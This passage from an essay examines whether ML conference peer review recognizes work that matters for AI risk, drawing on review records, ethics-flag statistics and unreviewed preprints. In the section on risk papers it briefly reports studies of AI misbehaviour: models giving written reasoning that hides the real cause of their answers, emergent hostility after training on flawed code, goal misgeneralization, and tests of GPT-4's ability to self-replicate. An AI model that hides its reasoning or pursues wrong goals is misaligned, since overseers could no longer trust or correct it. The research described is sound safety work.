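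That is almost exactly the phrase Dean quotes, and both may come from the two-level impact rating on that year's review form. The reviewer who gave the well-known verdict on distillation may therefore have just ticked a box rather than made a considered forecast. Someone seems to have ticked the same box for Ba and Caruana, but three other reviewers liked their paper enough to get it accepted. That year's duplicate committees disagreed so often that another committee might well have accepted the distillation paper too.

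The reviewers would have had a case on novelty, since Hinton and his co-authors credit Caruana and colleagues with showing earlier that a single network can imitate a group of models. But the verdict was badly wrong as a forecast. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that models soon became much larger and more expensive to run, and many researchers turned to distillation to shrink them. Reviewers in 2014 couldn't have known how far that growth would go. Google already had the problem that distillation solved, but a reviewer outside a large company had little reason to anticipate it.

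Distillation matters for AI risk because it lets abilities spread to cheaper models. Dean says that for several generations, Google's cheaper Gemini Flash model has been at least as good as the previous generation's Pro model.

### Mamba at ICLR 2024

Transformers use attention, which compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. A state space model instead carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, and its computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the current input determine how the model updates its summary, so it can keep what matters and drop the rest. They posted the preprint on 1 December 2023, while ICLR was still reviewing the paper.

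ICLR 2024 rejected the Mamba paper, to the surprise of many researchers. *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, a post by river on a forum about peer review, summarizes the reviewers' objections, which vary a good deal in quality.

| Objection | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| No comparison with H3, an earlier model that had published strong results | Fair. Gu and Dao added the comparison during the review, and Mamba came out ahead |
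| No results on Long Range Arena, a standard test for long sequences | Partly fair. The test's longest sequences have about 16,000 tokens, and the paper already had results on far longer ones |
| Too much reliance on how well the model predicts text, with no task such as summarizing long documents | Fair, since predicting text well does not guarantee usefulness |
| Measurements of speed but not of memory | Fair, and easy to fix |
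| Training memory that grows with the square of the length | Apparently mistaken, since the memory a state space model needs grows in proportion to the length |

One reviewer gave the paper a 3, a clear reject, and argued these points strongly. The area chair agreed. The other reviewers praised, among other things, the importance of the problem and the idea of letting the input control the model, so ICLR seems to have recognized why the paper might matter, but it wanted more evidence.

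A request for evidence is reasonable if the result could change the decision. The most serious doubt about Mamba was whether it beat the best earlier model of its kind, and Gu and Dao answered it before the decision with results that favored Mamba. The remaining objections were mostly requests for further tests. The conference was entitled to ask for these, but none would have shown whether the method would still work in models many times larger, which was the question that mattered most for AI risk. Few university groups could have tested that in the weeks available.

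A commenter on river's post notes that the Conference on Language Modeling accepted Mamba later in 2024, and another notes that ICML accepted its successor, Mamba-2. In 2025 ICLR itself published work that depended on Mamba. *Jamba* (Jamba Team, 2025) alternated Mamba layers with Transformer layers in a model that uses 94 billion parameters at a time. The model kept some attention layers, which suggests that Mamba complements the Transformer more than it replaces it. The paper has had only a modest effect on a sensible estimate of AI risk, even though its rejection is famous.

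### RoBERTa, Chinchilla and the value of training longer

Google researchers published the language model BERT in 2018. In July 2019, Liu, Ott and colleagues released *RoBERTa*, which kept BERT's design but trained it more carefully and on more data. In their anonymous submission to ICLR 2020, they called the work a replication study. They found that BERT had been "significantly undertrained" and, with better training, could match or beat every model published after it.

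ICLR 2020 rejected RoBERTa but accepted ALBERT and ELECTRA, two other papers that improved on BERT, so the subject doesn't explain the rejection. Reviewers gave both accepted papers scores of 8, 8 and 6, and ALBERT became a spotlight (shaohua0116, 2019, *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data*). ALBERT's new mechanism was to reuse the same parameters in many layers, and ELECTRA's was to train a model to spot words that another model had swapped in. RoBERTa was a replication study with no new mechanism, and reviewers who score papers on originality will tend to mark down such a study.

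Yet RoBERTa's result was arguably the most informative of the three for estimating what AI systems can do. Researchers had been crediting new designs with gains that the old design could also achieve. An informed reader should have concluded that existing models could do more with further training than their published scores suggested.

Three years later, DeepMind researchers reached a similar conclusion in the Chinchilla paper, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2022. They found that the largest language models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same amount of computation.

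The two papers differ in ways that could justify different decisions. DeepMind derived a general rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, which is more useful to other researchers than a better way to train one model. But the field had also changed. In 2019 many reviewers still saw longer training as a way to win benchmarks without contributing an idea. By 2022 GPT-3 had made scale a research subject.

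### GPT-3, an early success

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. They gave each model a description of a task, often with a few worked examples, and let it continue the text, with no further training for that task. The largest model did much better than the smaller ones, and on some tasks it came close to systems built for that task alone.

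NeurIPS's review page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) has four reviews. Reviewer 1 called the work a "seminal paper", promised to fight for an oral presentation and recommended it for best paper. This reviewer had not expected a large network to perform language tasks without task-specific training, and took the result as a hint of what would soon be possible. Reviewer 2 pointed out that GPT-2 had already worked the same way, but valued the evidence that the ability grows with model size. Reviewer 3 thought that either large models reason surprisingly well or the field's tests are too weak to show that they don't, and that either finding would be worth knowing.

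Reviewer 4 also recommended acceptance but found "a lack of scientific contributions and insights". The reviewer considered the gains "not that surprising" because the model had more data, parameters and computation. Among the weaknesses, the reviewer asked whether the improvement would continue at a thousand times the size, which was the question most relevant to AI risk in the four reviews.

The NeurIPS area chair for "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, wrote in the meta-review that its scientific insights were limited and its contribution was "largely engineering", but accepted it for its experiments and analysis. The paper was selected for an oral presentation and won one of three best paper awards (NeurIPS, 2020). The other two awards went to theoretical papers.

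Judged by acceptance and prizes, the committee did about as well as it could have, but the reviews give a more mixed picture of its reasons. Only Reviewer 1 wrote at any length about what the result meant for the future of AI. Reviewers treated misuse as a topic for the paper to discuss. They praised the section on bias, energy use and fake news articles, and Reviewer 3 wanted more of it in the main text. The area chair noted that a big language model could attract malicious actors and was satisfied that the paper had dealt with this. Nobody wrote that the finding itself should raise a reader's estimate of the harm AI could do.

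The paper also had advantages that few others share. It included an enormous set of experiments and had been public since May 2020. Reviewer 4 complained about the media attention, and the field already knew the result by the time a committee honored the paper in December.

### The Transformer and learning from human preferences

NeurIPS 2017 accepted two landmark papers as posters. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all later language models use. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described the method later used to train those models to behave as assistants.

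*Attention is All you Need* (2017), the Transformer paper, was "a clear accept" for Reviewer 1 on NeurIPS's review page. Reviewer 1 spent a long time reimplementing the method and predicted it would affect language processing almost immediately, but wrote that none of the underlying techniques was strikingly novel in itself. Reviewer 2 praised "an entirely novel architecture" but wanted clearer definitions and separate tests on long sentences. Reviewer 3 found the paper easy to follow and hoped for a longer version.

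All three reviewers of "Attention Is All You Need" assessed it well as a paper on machine translation. They noticed that training was much faster because it no longer had to proceed one word at a time. None of them wrote that faster training would allow much larger models, which is why the paper matters for AI risk. Perhaps no reviewer could have been expected to, since the paper reported tests only on translation and grammatical parsing.

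The paper on human preferences, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, dealt with tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second network learns a reward *r* for each moment, so that the total *R* over a clip predicts the choice:

Pr(clip 1 preferred) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

The system then learns to maximize the predicted reward. If clip 1 has a total predicted reward of 3 and clip 2 has a total of 2, the model predicts that people will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time.

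The three reviewers on NeurIPS's review page for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) disagreed about the paper's value. Reviewer 1 wanted to accept it because the problem was important and the results were promising, and expected it to get a lot of attention. Reviewer 2 considered it a trivial extension of earlier methods. Reviewer 3 found it clear and sound but "rather incremental", and saw little new in it beyond using deep networks to apply known preference methods to harder tasks.

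Reviewers 2 and 3 described the paper correctly, since the authors also presented scale as their main contribution. But the result showed that a method known from small problems also worked on hard ones with a practical amount of human time, which later made it useful. InstructGPT applied the approach to GPT-3 in 2022, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion.

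The reviewers also noticed that in some experiments, systems trained on the learned reward did better than systems trained on the true one. Reviewer 3 found this highly unexpected and wanted a more rigorous analysis. Reviewer 1 suspected that the comparisons reflected how promising a situation was as well as its immediate reward, which would make learning easier. Reviewer 1 also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. Mismatch between the two became a central safety problem, because a system that maximizes an imperfect learned reward can score highly while doing something people do not want.

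One reviewer found the weak point. None of the three reviews mentions safety, although the paper's introduction connected the method to worries about systems whose objectives differ from ours.

In these reviews and those of GPT-3, reviewers most often played down a paper by saying that it only made known techniques work at a larger scale or on harder problems. This was usually accurate, and with most papers it is a good reason for a lower score. But much of the progress in AI since 2017 has come from this kind of work. If many reviewers share the habit, assigning more reviewers to each paper will not correct it. These three papers were all accepted anyway, so the habit may mostly affect which papers get talks and prizes.

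### Papers about the risks themselves

A paper's importance to AI risk is easier to see when AI risk is its subject. Three well-known papers of this kind all passed review, one with distinction.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, describes systems that stay capable in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there. In one experiment, a program learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level. People usually expect a program to become clumsy when its surroundings change, but this one competently did something else. This answers the objections a skeptical reviewer could fairly have raised, that every learning system fails in new surroundings and that a coin in a simple game proves little about advanced AI. ICML published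 the paper in 2022, about fourteen months after the first preprint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it chose an answer. The researchers arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always option (A). On the next question, models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote justifications that didn't mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a poster in 2023. By the definition of a risk-relevant result, it deserved more prominence than most of that year's program, because it bears directly on whether people can supervise AI by reading its reasoning.

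In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which they called emergent misalignment. After they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation that summer.

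These decisions are evidence that conferences don't reject papers for reporting bad news about AI. But all three papers present their bad news as an experiment with a clear comparison, which reviewers know best how to judge. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of how a committee would treat an argument without experiments, or a rough demonstration by an unknown author. The papers are also among the best known in AI safety, possibly in part because they were accepted.

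### Test-of-time awards

Several conferences give awards to older papers to try to correct their initial judgments. The best-known example also shows how stories about peer review become distorted.

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues wrote two papers on word2vec in 2013. Mikolov says, in a statement published by CIIRC, a research institute in Prague, that ICLR rejected the first, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013). The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as an ICLR workshop poster. The second, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, made the method faster and more accurate, partly by skipping many occurrences of very common words. NeurIPS accepted it the same year and gave it a Test of Time award ten years later (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper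 Awards*).

*From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, a popular retelling, merges the two and states that the rejected paper itself won the award. It omits that a second committee accepted the follow-up paper within months. It also attributes the rejection to reviewers' distrust of new paradigms, without quoting the reviews.

A conference gives Test of Time awards only to papers it published, so a paper it rejected cannot win one there. In 2024, NeurIPS honored two papers from 2014, including one on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, according to Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*. The distillation paper was submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 too, but it was not eligible because NeurIPS had not published it. NeurIPS also rejected *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, another paper from that period, despite scores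 of 8, 8 and 7, according to Joanne's forum post *Rejection ≠ Failure*. AISTATS, a smaller conference, published it and gave it a Test of Time award in 2025.

The awards also tend to go to papers whose influence is obvious by then. The winner NeurIPS (2025) announced, a paper on detecting objects in images, had more than 56,700 citations. ICLR introduced its award in 2024, and the program chairs chose a paper they judged to have had a lasting impact (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners*, 2024). That paper introduced variational autoencoders, networks that learn a compressed description of their data and can generate new examples from it. The runner-up, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, is more relevant to risk. It showed that changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image, a weakness researchers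 have still not eliminated.

An award given after ten years comes too late to help people notice danger. Researchers who study peer review can use the winners as a list of influential papers, but the list includes only papers that the conference accepted.

### Selection and hindsight

Conferences initially rejected four of the ten papers in the table. Ten papers are too few to estimate precisely how often conferences initially reject landmark papers. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

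They are not a random sample. People retell a rejection because it is surprising, so famous papers with a rejection in their past are more likely to end up in a discussion of peer review. Let *p* be the share of landmark papers that a conference first rejected, and suppose that such a paper is *k* times as likely as the others to get onto the list. The share of rejections on the list is then

*q* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

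If *k* is 3, a true rejection rate of 18% is enough to produce a list in which 40% of the papers were rejected. Rejection may also prevent a paper from ever becoming a landmark, which biases the list in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

Estimating the rate requires a list of papers chosen without knowledge of the review decisions. The list could be drawn from the techniques that developers name in technical reports on their current systems, or from the results that forecasters say changed their estimates most. The ICML 2023 study comes closest to this, but it selected papers by citations.

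Hindsight also distorts judgments of individual cases. Once a paper has changed the field, its importance looks obvious, and a reviewer who missed it looks foolish. But if ten of the 1,678 submissions to NeurIPS 2014 turned out to have a major impact, a reviewer who wrote "unlikely to have significant impact" on every submission would have been right more than 99% of the time. That reviewer would also have missed all ten important papers, so a high rate of correct predictions doesn't show that a committee can recognize important work.

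A better way to judge an old review is to ask whether its objections would also have applied to papers that had little influence. "The method extends earlier work without difficulty" is true of thousands of forgotten papers, so a reviewer who wrote it about learning from human preferences made an understandable mistake. The claim that Mamba's training memory grows with the square of the sequence length is less excusable, because the reviewer could have checked it at the time.

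### How much a rejection delayed

Defenders of peer review can argue that these rejections did little harm because researchers were already using the preprints, and the dates largely support them. RoBERTa and Mamba were both public before ICLR decided on them, RoBERTa by about five months. The word2vec team released its code, and Mikolov considers that release very important to word2vec's success. Acceptance also made little difference to when work was put to use. A reviewer of the Transformer paper called it "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to replicate it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is closely related to InstructGPT, in the same week in 2022 that the InstructGPT paper was presented at NeurIPS.

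On this view, formal publication records what the field has already noticed, so someone watching for risk-relevant results should read preprints. That is mostly right for these ten papers. It also means their reviews are a poor test of whether committees can recognize important work on their own, because several reviewers knew how much excitement the paper they were reviewing had caused.

Review improved at least one paper. Gu and Dao compared Mamba with H3 because a reviewer insisted, which gave readers of the preprint better evidence. But rejection also discouraged Vinyals, who moved on to other topics after NeurIPS turned down the distillation paper, according to Quanta Magazine.

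The reply is weakest for little-known authors. Google researchers wrote the first word2vec paper and the distillation paper, Facebook's AI laboratory led the work on RoBERTa, and Gu and Dao were already well known for their earlier work on fast sequence models. Thousands of people were ready to read whatever they posted. A student who finds that a common safeguard fails can post a preprint just as easily, but if no venue accepts it, people may have no reason to open it.

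## Whether reviewers are asked about risk

Reviewers of the papers on GPT-3 and learning from human preferences wrote little about AI risk, and today's review forms would not prompt them to write much more. The forms include questions about a paper's value to other researchers and about harm the work might do, but none about whether the result matters for AI risk.

### What the forms mean by significance

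NeurIPS and ICML reviewers rate a paper's soundness, clarity, originality and significance from 1 to 4. NeurIPS calls soundness "quality", and ICML calls clarity "presentation". ICLR's guide has four questions about similar qualities. Importance for AI risk would most naturally count under significance.

| Conference | What reviewers consider under significance in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | "Are the results impactful for the community?" Are researchers or practitioners likely to use the ideas or build on them? |
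| ICML | Does the paper advance understanding, capabilities or practice in machine learning? Could it influence later research or applications? |
| ICLR | Does it contribute new knowledge and "sufficient value to the community"? |

"The community" here means people who study or use machine learning. ICML's rating scale is even narrower, since it measures the contribution "to the research area being studied". ICML also counts advancing capabilities as a merit. A method that gives many groups an ability that only a few companies had before could therefore score well for its usefulness rather than its relevance to AI risk.

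A finding that a safeguard fails fits the review forms less easily. Nothing in the forms stops a reviewer from calling it significant because practitioners rely on the safeguard. But NeurIPS's guidance on negative results rules out findings about "something few people would need or want", which could exclude a warning about a danger that few people study yet.

### Checklists and impact statements

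NeurIPS authors wrote broader impact statements in 2020 and have filled in a checklist since 2021. In one item, they answer yes, no or not applicable to whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts, and explain their answer. In its guidelines, NeurIPS tells authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that gives wrong results, and from misuse. It tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is usually not grounds for rejection.

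*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a paper on what leading AI agents can achieve in scientific machine learning, for example, answers yes to the checklist question because it discusses benefits for research and, in an appendix, possible misuse "at a high level". That is a proper answer, but the checklist has no question about what the results imply about how soon AI could do research without people, which is mainly what someone estimating AI risk would want to know.

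ICML asks reviewers whether authors have adequately covered limitations and potential negative societal impact, and a reviewer who thinks they have can answer "yes" without elaborating. Unaddressed ethical considerations rule out the top two overall scores and can justify the lowest. Both conferences want reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms, but neither gives credit for discovering a danger.

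### How ethics review works

A reviewer who sees a possible ethical problem can raise an ethics flag, which asks for a further examination of the paper. Area chairs at NeurIPS can do this too. The NeurIPS form lists eight kinds of major concern:

- research on human subjects
- privacy, copyright and consent
- data quality and representativeness
- safety and security
- discrimination, bias and unfairness
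- deception and harassment
- environmental impact
- human rights, including surveillance

NeurIPS asks reviewers to flag a concern only if it would justify rejection if true, and not to lower their score for it before the ethics review. If the problem is already clear, they should take it straight to the area chair. Its examples are a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and a paper that ignores dual use, meaning that a method can be used for harm as well as good.

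Volunteer ethics reviewers then read up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July, according to the NeurIPS (2026) call for volunteers. They comment on risks and recommend changes, and the authors can reply. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds alone, though only in extreme cases.

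The NeurIPS code of ethics asks authors whether people could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill", and whether it could cause serious accidents. These questions cover much of the risk from misuse and accidents, but none of the code's eight areas of concern mentions loss of human control over AI.

The list of concerns on ICML's review form has no safety option. The closest options are inappropriate applications (e.g. human rights) and privacy and security (e.g. personal information). Flagging a concern is marked as optional in the copy of the form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

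ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper may violate its code of ethics and, if so, why. The area chair, program chairs and ethics board resolve the case. Under a rule for the 2023 conference, flagged papers on models with possible ethical biases, such as large language models, stayed with the program chairs rather than going to the ethics committee if nobody had deployed the model and there was no immediate harm. A rule like this keeps early warnings about future systems from reaching ethics specialists.

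ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, written for natural language processing conferences, define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Under this definition, a danger that ordinary research in the field creates would not count until the norms changed.

An ethics flag can work against a paper that exposes a danger. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a forum post about a meeting with the organizers, lists "attack methods without mitigation" among reviewers' concerns. A paper that shows a safeguard failing but offers no remedy fits that description. NeurIPS reviewers could also object to a paper that exposed a security vulnerability if its authors had not followed the system owner's disclosure procedures.

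### How many papers reviewers flag

Reviewers flag a small share of submissions. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the 2021 figure, and the next two come from the NeurIPS ethics review chairs (2023). For ICLR, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues counted flags in the public reviews in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

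| Conference | Papers flagged | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 9,122 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 | 10,858 | 4.37% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | 13,321 | 3.77% |
| ICLR 2022 | 107 | 3,375 | 3.2% |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | 19,525 | 5.6% |

(The ICLR 2022 share uses Huang's count of papers with scores.) The number of flags at ICLR rose tenfold in four years, but submissions rose almost sixfold, so the share of submissions flagged less than doubled. Part of that increase may be unrelated to harm, because in 2026 ICLR treated undisclosed use of language models as a violation of its code of ethics. NeurIPS did not include a flag count in its retrospective on the 2025 process.

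Many ethics flags lead to no further action. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, put the 2022 total at 500, slightly above the later figure. Of the 419 flagged main-track papers in their count, 103 had no apparent ethical issue. At ACL, a language processing conference, the ethics chairs decided that 75 of 391 flagged papers needed a full review, and the committee recommended rejecting four, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

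Ethics flags seldom determine whether a paper is accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds. It accepted eight others on condition that ethical problems be fixed, and all eight got in. Flagged papers had an acceptance rate of 16%, compared with 25.6% for all submissions, but Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented.

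Flags also seem to have little effect on the research itself. Nishi and colleagues traced 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that authors resubmitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) had relevant changes to methods or procedures. Some of the flags were probably mistaken, so not every paper needed changes, and the study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. But authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection.

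### What the flags are about

No published count separates flags for dangerous capabilities, such as help building weapons, from other flags. The closest category at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023 was "inappropriate potential applications and impact".

| Area flagged, NeurIPS main track | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
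| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Failure to comply with the code of ethics | – | – | 53 |
| All flagged papers | 265 | 362 | 395 |

A paper can appear in several rows. Much of the rise in 2023 probably occurred because the form began to require reviewers to name an area. In 2022, reviewers named no area for 80 flagged papers.

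Privacy, legal compliance and research practice, the areas that cover consent and rights to data, together drew more than twice as many flags as applications and impact in every year, with 191 against 76 in 2023. Those 76 papers were 19% of the papers flagged (NeurIPS gives 21% because it divides by the 2022 total), but even they are not a count of dangerous capabilities. The common problems Bengio and colleagues describe include fake text and faces for misinformation, facial recognition, police profiling, and attacks on public systems without proper warning to their owners. Some of these involve misuse of AI, but none is a finding that AI systems have become more capable or harder to control than people thought.

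ICLR's flags had a similar emphasis in 2025. According to CSPaper, the largest group, 38 cases, concerned the legality of data, and substantial numbers concerned misuse and privacy. The 2026 NeurIPS form has a separate option for safety and security, which could eventually give a better count, but NeurIPS has not published one.

### Two committees and three shared flags

The duplicate committees of NeurIPS 2021 provide the only direct test of how consistently reviewers raise flags. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one set of committees flagged 23 of the 882 papers both sets reviewed and the other flagged 22, with only three flagged papers in common.

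If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three, about five times as many, and chance would produce three or more only about one time in sixty. The flags therefore reflect something about the papers, but they are still very unreliable. If one committee flagged a paper, the other had about a 13% chance of flagging it too, compared with 2% if the first had not flagged it. With so few papers, the 13% could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 34%, but even 34% is well below the corresponding 49% for acceptance.

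The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems committees miss. If every flag was justified and every paper with a real problem was equally likely to get one, each committee caught about 13% of the problem papers, and the 882 submissions contained about 169 of them (23 × 22 / 3).

The first assumption is certainly wrong. Of the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers examined, both found no issue in about 35%. If we remove that proportion from each list but keep the three papers that appear on both, the estimated catch rate rises to 20% and the estimated total falls to about 71 papers. The second assumption makes the estimated catch rate too high, because two committees are most likely to agree on the most obvious problems.

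Almost all flagged submissions were flagged by a single reviewer, and only 8 of the 9,122 submissions were flagged by more than one. The program chairs knew that reviewers had missed some papers, so they searched the submissions for withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. This worked because they knew which words to look for, but such a search can't find a danger that nobody has named yet.

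Ethics committees at security conferences also act only when a reviewer raises a concern, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). Senior researchers interviewed for the study disagreed about whether reviewers should rate the severity of ethical problems or just flag them. Three opposed scores, saying they make reviewers think less.

Reviewers had a checkbox and written guidelines for ethical problems but have neither for relevance to AI risk, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more about relevance than they did about ethics.

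### Whether conferences should judge risk

One argument against asking reviewers to judge risk is that they are poorly suited to it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that reviewers may lack the qualifications for ethics review or be unwilling to spend time on it, and that an extra step could delay decisions and invite abuse. Rejections based on flags as inconsistent as those of 2021 would be largely arbitrary.

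Another argument concerns open inquiry. Luccioni and colleagues wanted conferences to teach authors about possible harms and dual uses without penalizing them for important technical work. They also noted that laws and ethical standards differ between countries. If describing a danger frankly could get a paper rejected, authors would have a reason to leave it out.

One argument for asking reviewers about risk is that many researchers face no other check. University ethics boards mainly protect study participants, and access to these boards varies greatly between countries. Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford have set up broader reviews, but a student elsewhere may never meet anyone whose job is to ask what a result could lead to. NeurIPS states in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) that researchers can no longer simply assume their work will benefit the world. In 2022, the US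 National Academies called for publication review to cover ethical and societal implications.

This is a good argument for asking about consequences, but conferences are badly placed to stop dangerous work. By the time review begins, authors have usually finished their experiments and may have posted a preprint. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose an ethics review early in a project. They also want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

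Reviewers need much less power to recognize a risk-relevant result than to stop one. A conference could ask them how a finding, if true, would change their estimate of AI risk, and not use the answer in deciding whether to accept the paper. Authors would then have little reason to hide bad news. Lack of expertise would still be a problem, and the answers would be noisy. But the 2014 impact ratings suggest that a separate question can draw on knowledge that an overall score doesn't capture.

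## Important results that conferences never review or review too late

A question about AI risk on the review form would only help with submitted papers. Many results that changed estimates of AI risk came out as preprints, company reports or blog posts, and some still have no peer-reviewed version. People had to check these results in other ways, with uneven success.

### Six results from release to review

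The table tracks six of these results up to early December 2026. All six are famous, and several are known for bypassing review, so they can't show how often important results go unreviewed or are reviewed too late.

| Result | First release | Peer-reviewed version | Delay | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws for language models | January 2020 | None | Almost seven years so far | Replication, which corrected part of it |
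| GPT-4 report | March 2023 | None | Almost four years so far | Outside testing, public use |
| OpenAI's o1 | September 2024 | None | Over two years so far | Outside testing, public use, replication by a competitor |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | *Nature*, September 2025 | Eight months | Public use, replication |
| METR's study of task length | March 2025 | NeurIPS, accepted September 2025 | Six months | New measurements on later models |
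| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 2026 | None | Six weeks so far | Machine-checked proofs, simpler follow-up proofs |

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably with size. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word of a text better. For a model with *N* parameters and plenty of training data, the loss followed

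*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076,

where *N*₀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%, and similar rules held for data and computation. An informed reader had good reason to conclude that companies could get more capable models by paying for larger ones.

GPT-3 supported the trend a few months later, but part of the paper's advice was wrong. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in March 2022 that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. After a thousandfold increase in computation, the 2020 advice leads to a model about five times too large. Reviewers probably would not have caught the mistake, since DeepMind had to train more than 400 models to find it.

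OpenAI published its GPT-4 report without disclosing the model's size, training data or training computation, citing competition and safety. It also published a system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. More than 50 outside experts had tested early versions of GPT-4. One group, now called METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it ineffective at this. The outside experts used the system itself, which conference reviewers rarely do, but OpenAI had chosen them, and METR's team did not have the final version.

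Public access to GPT-4 let more people check OpenAI's claims about it. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a bar exam. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later showed that this ranking relied on February exams, when many people are retaking the test after failing it. Compared with people who took the exam in July, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. OpenAI also reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. This claim matters more for forecasting, but outsiders could not check it because OpenAI left out the figures they would need.

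OpenAI's o1 model reasons at length before it answers, and OpenAI published charts showing that its accuracy on contest mathematics rose with the computation spent on each answer. The charts did not give the amounts of computation, but the result meant that the size of a training run had become a less reliable guide to what a model could do.

The best check came from a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1*, a preprint posted on 22 January 2025, described how to train a model similar to o1 by reinforcement learning. It appeared 132 days after o1's release, which is slightly less time than NeurIPS 2026 took to decide on its papers. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model, and within days a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30.

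The reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper appeared in *Nature*'s issue of 18 September 2025, according to cdmHUB, an engineering research site. By then people had downloaded R1 more than 10.9 million times, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*. R1 was not the first, though, because NeurIPS reviewed GPT-3 in 2020.

Review still improved the paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers by describing the model in less human terms and explaining more about its training data and safety. The published supplement also gave a training cost, about $294,000, which DeepSeek had not disclosed in the preprint or elsewhere. This covers only turning an existing model into R1, and DeepSeek had already spent nearly $6 million on the final training run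 of that model. The $294,000 figure may still be the most risk-relevant number in the paper, because it shows how cheaply a group that already had a good model could add reasoning to it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured how long a task an AI can complete. Its researchers estimated how long skilled people need for 170 tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

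Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

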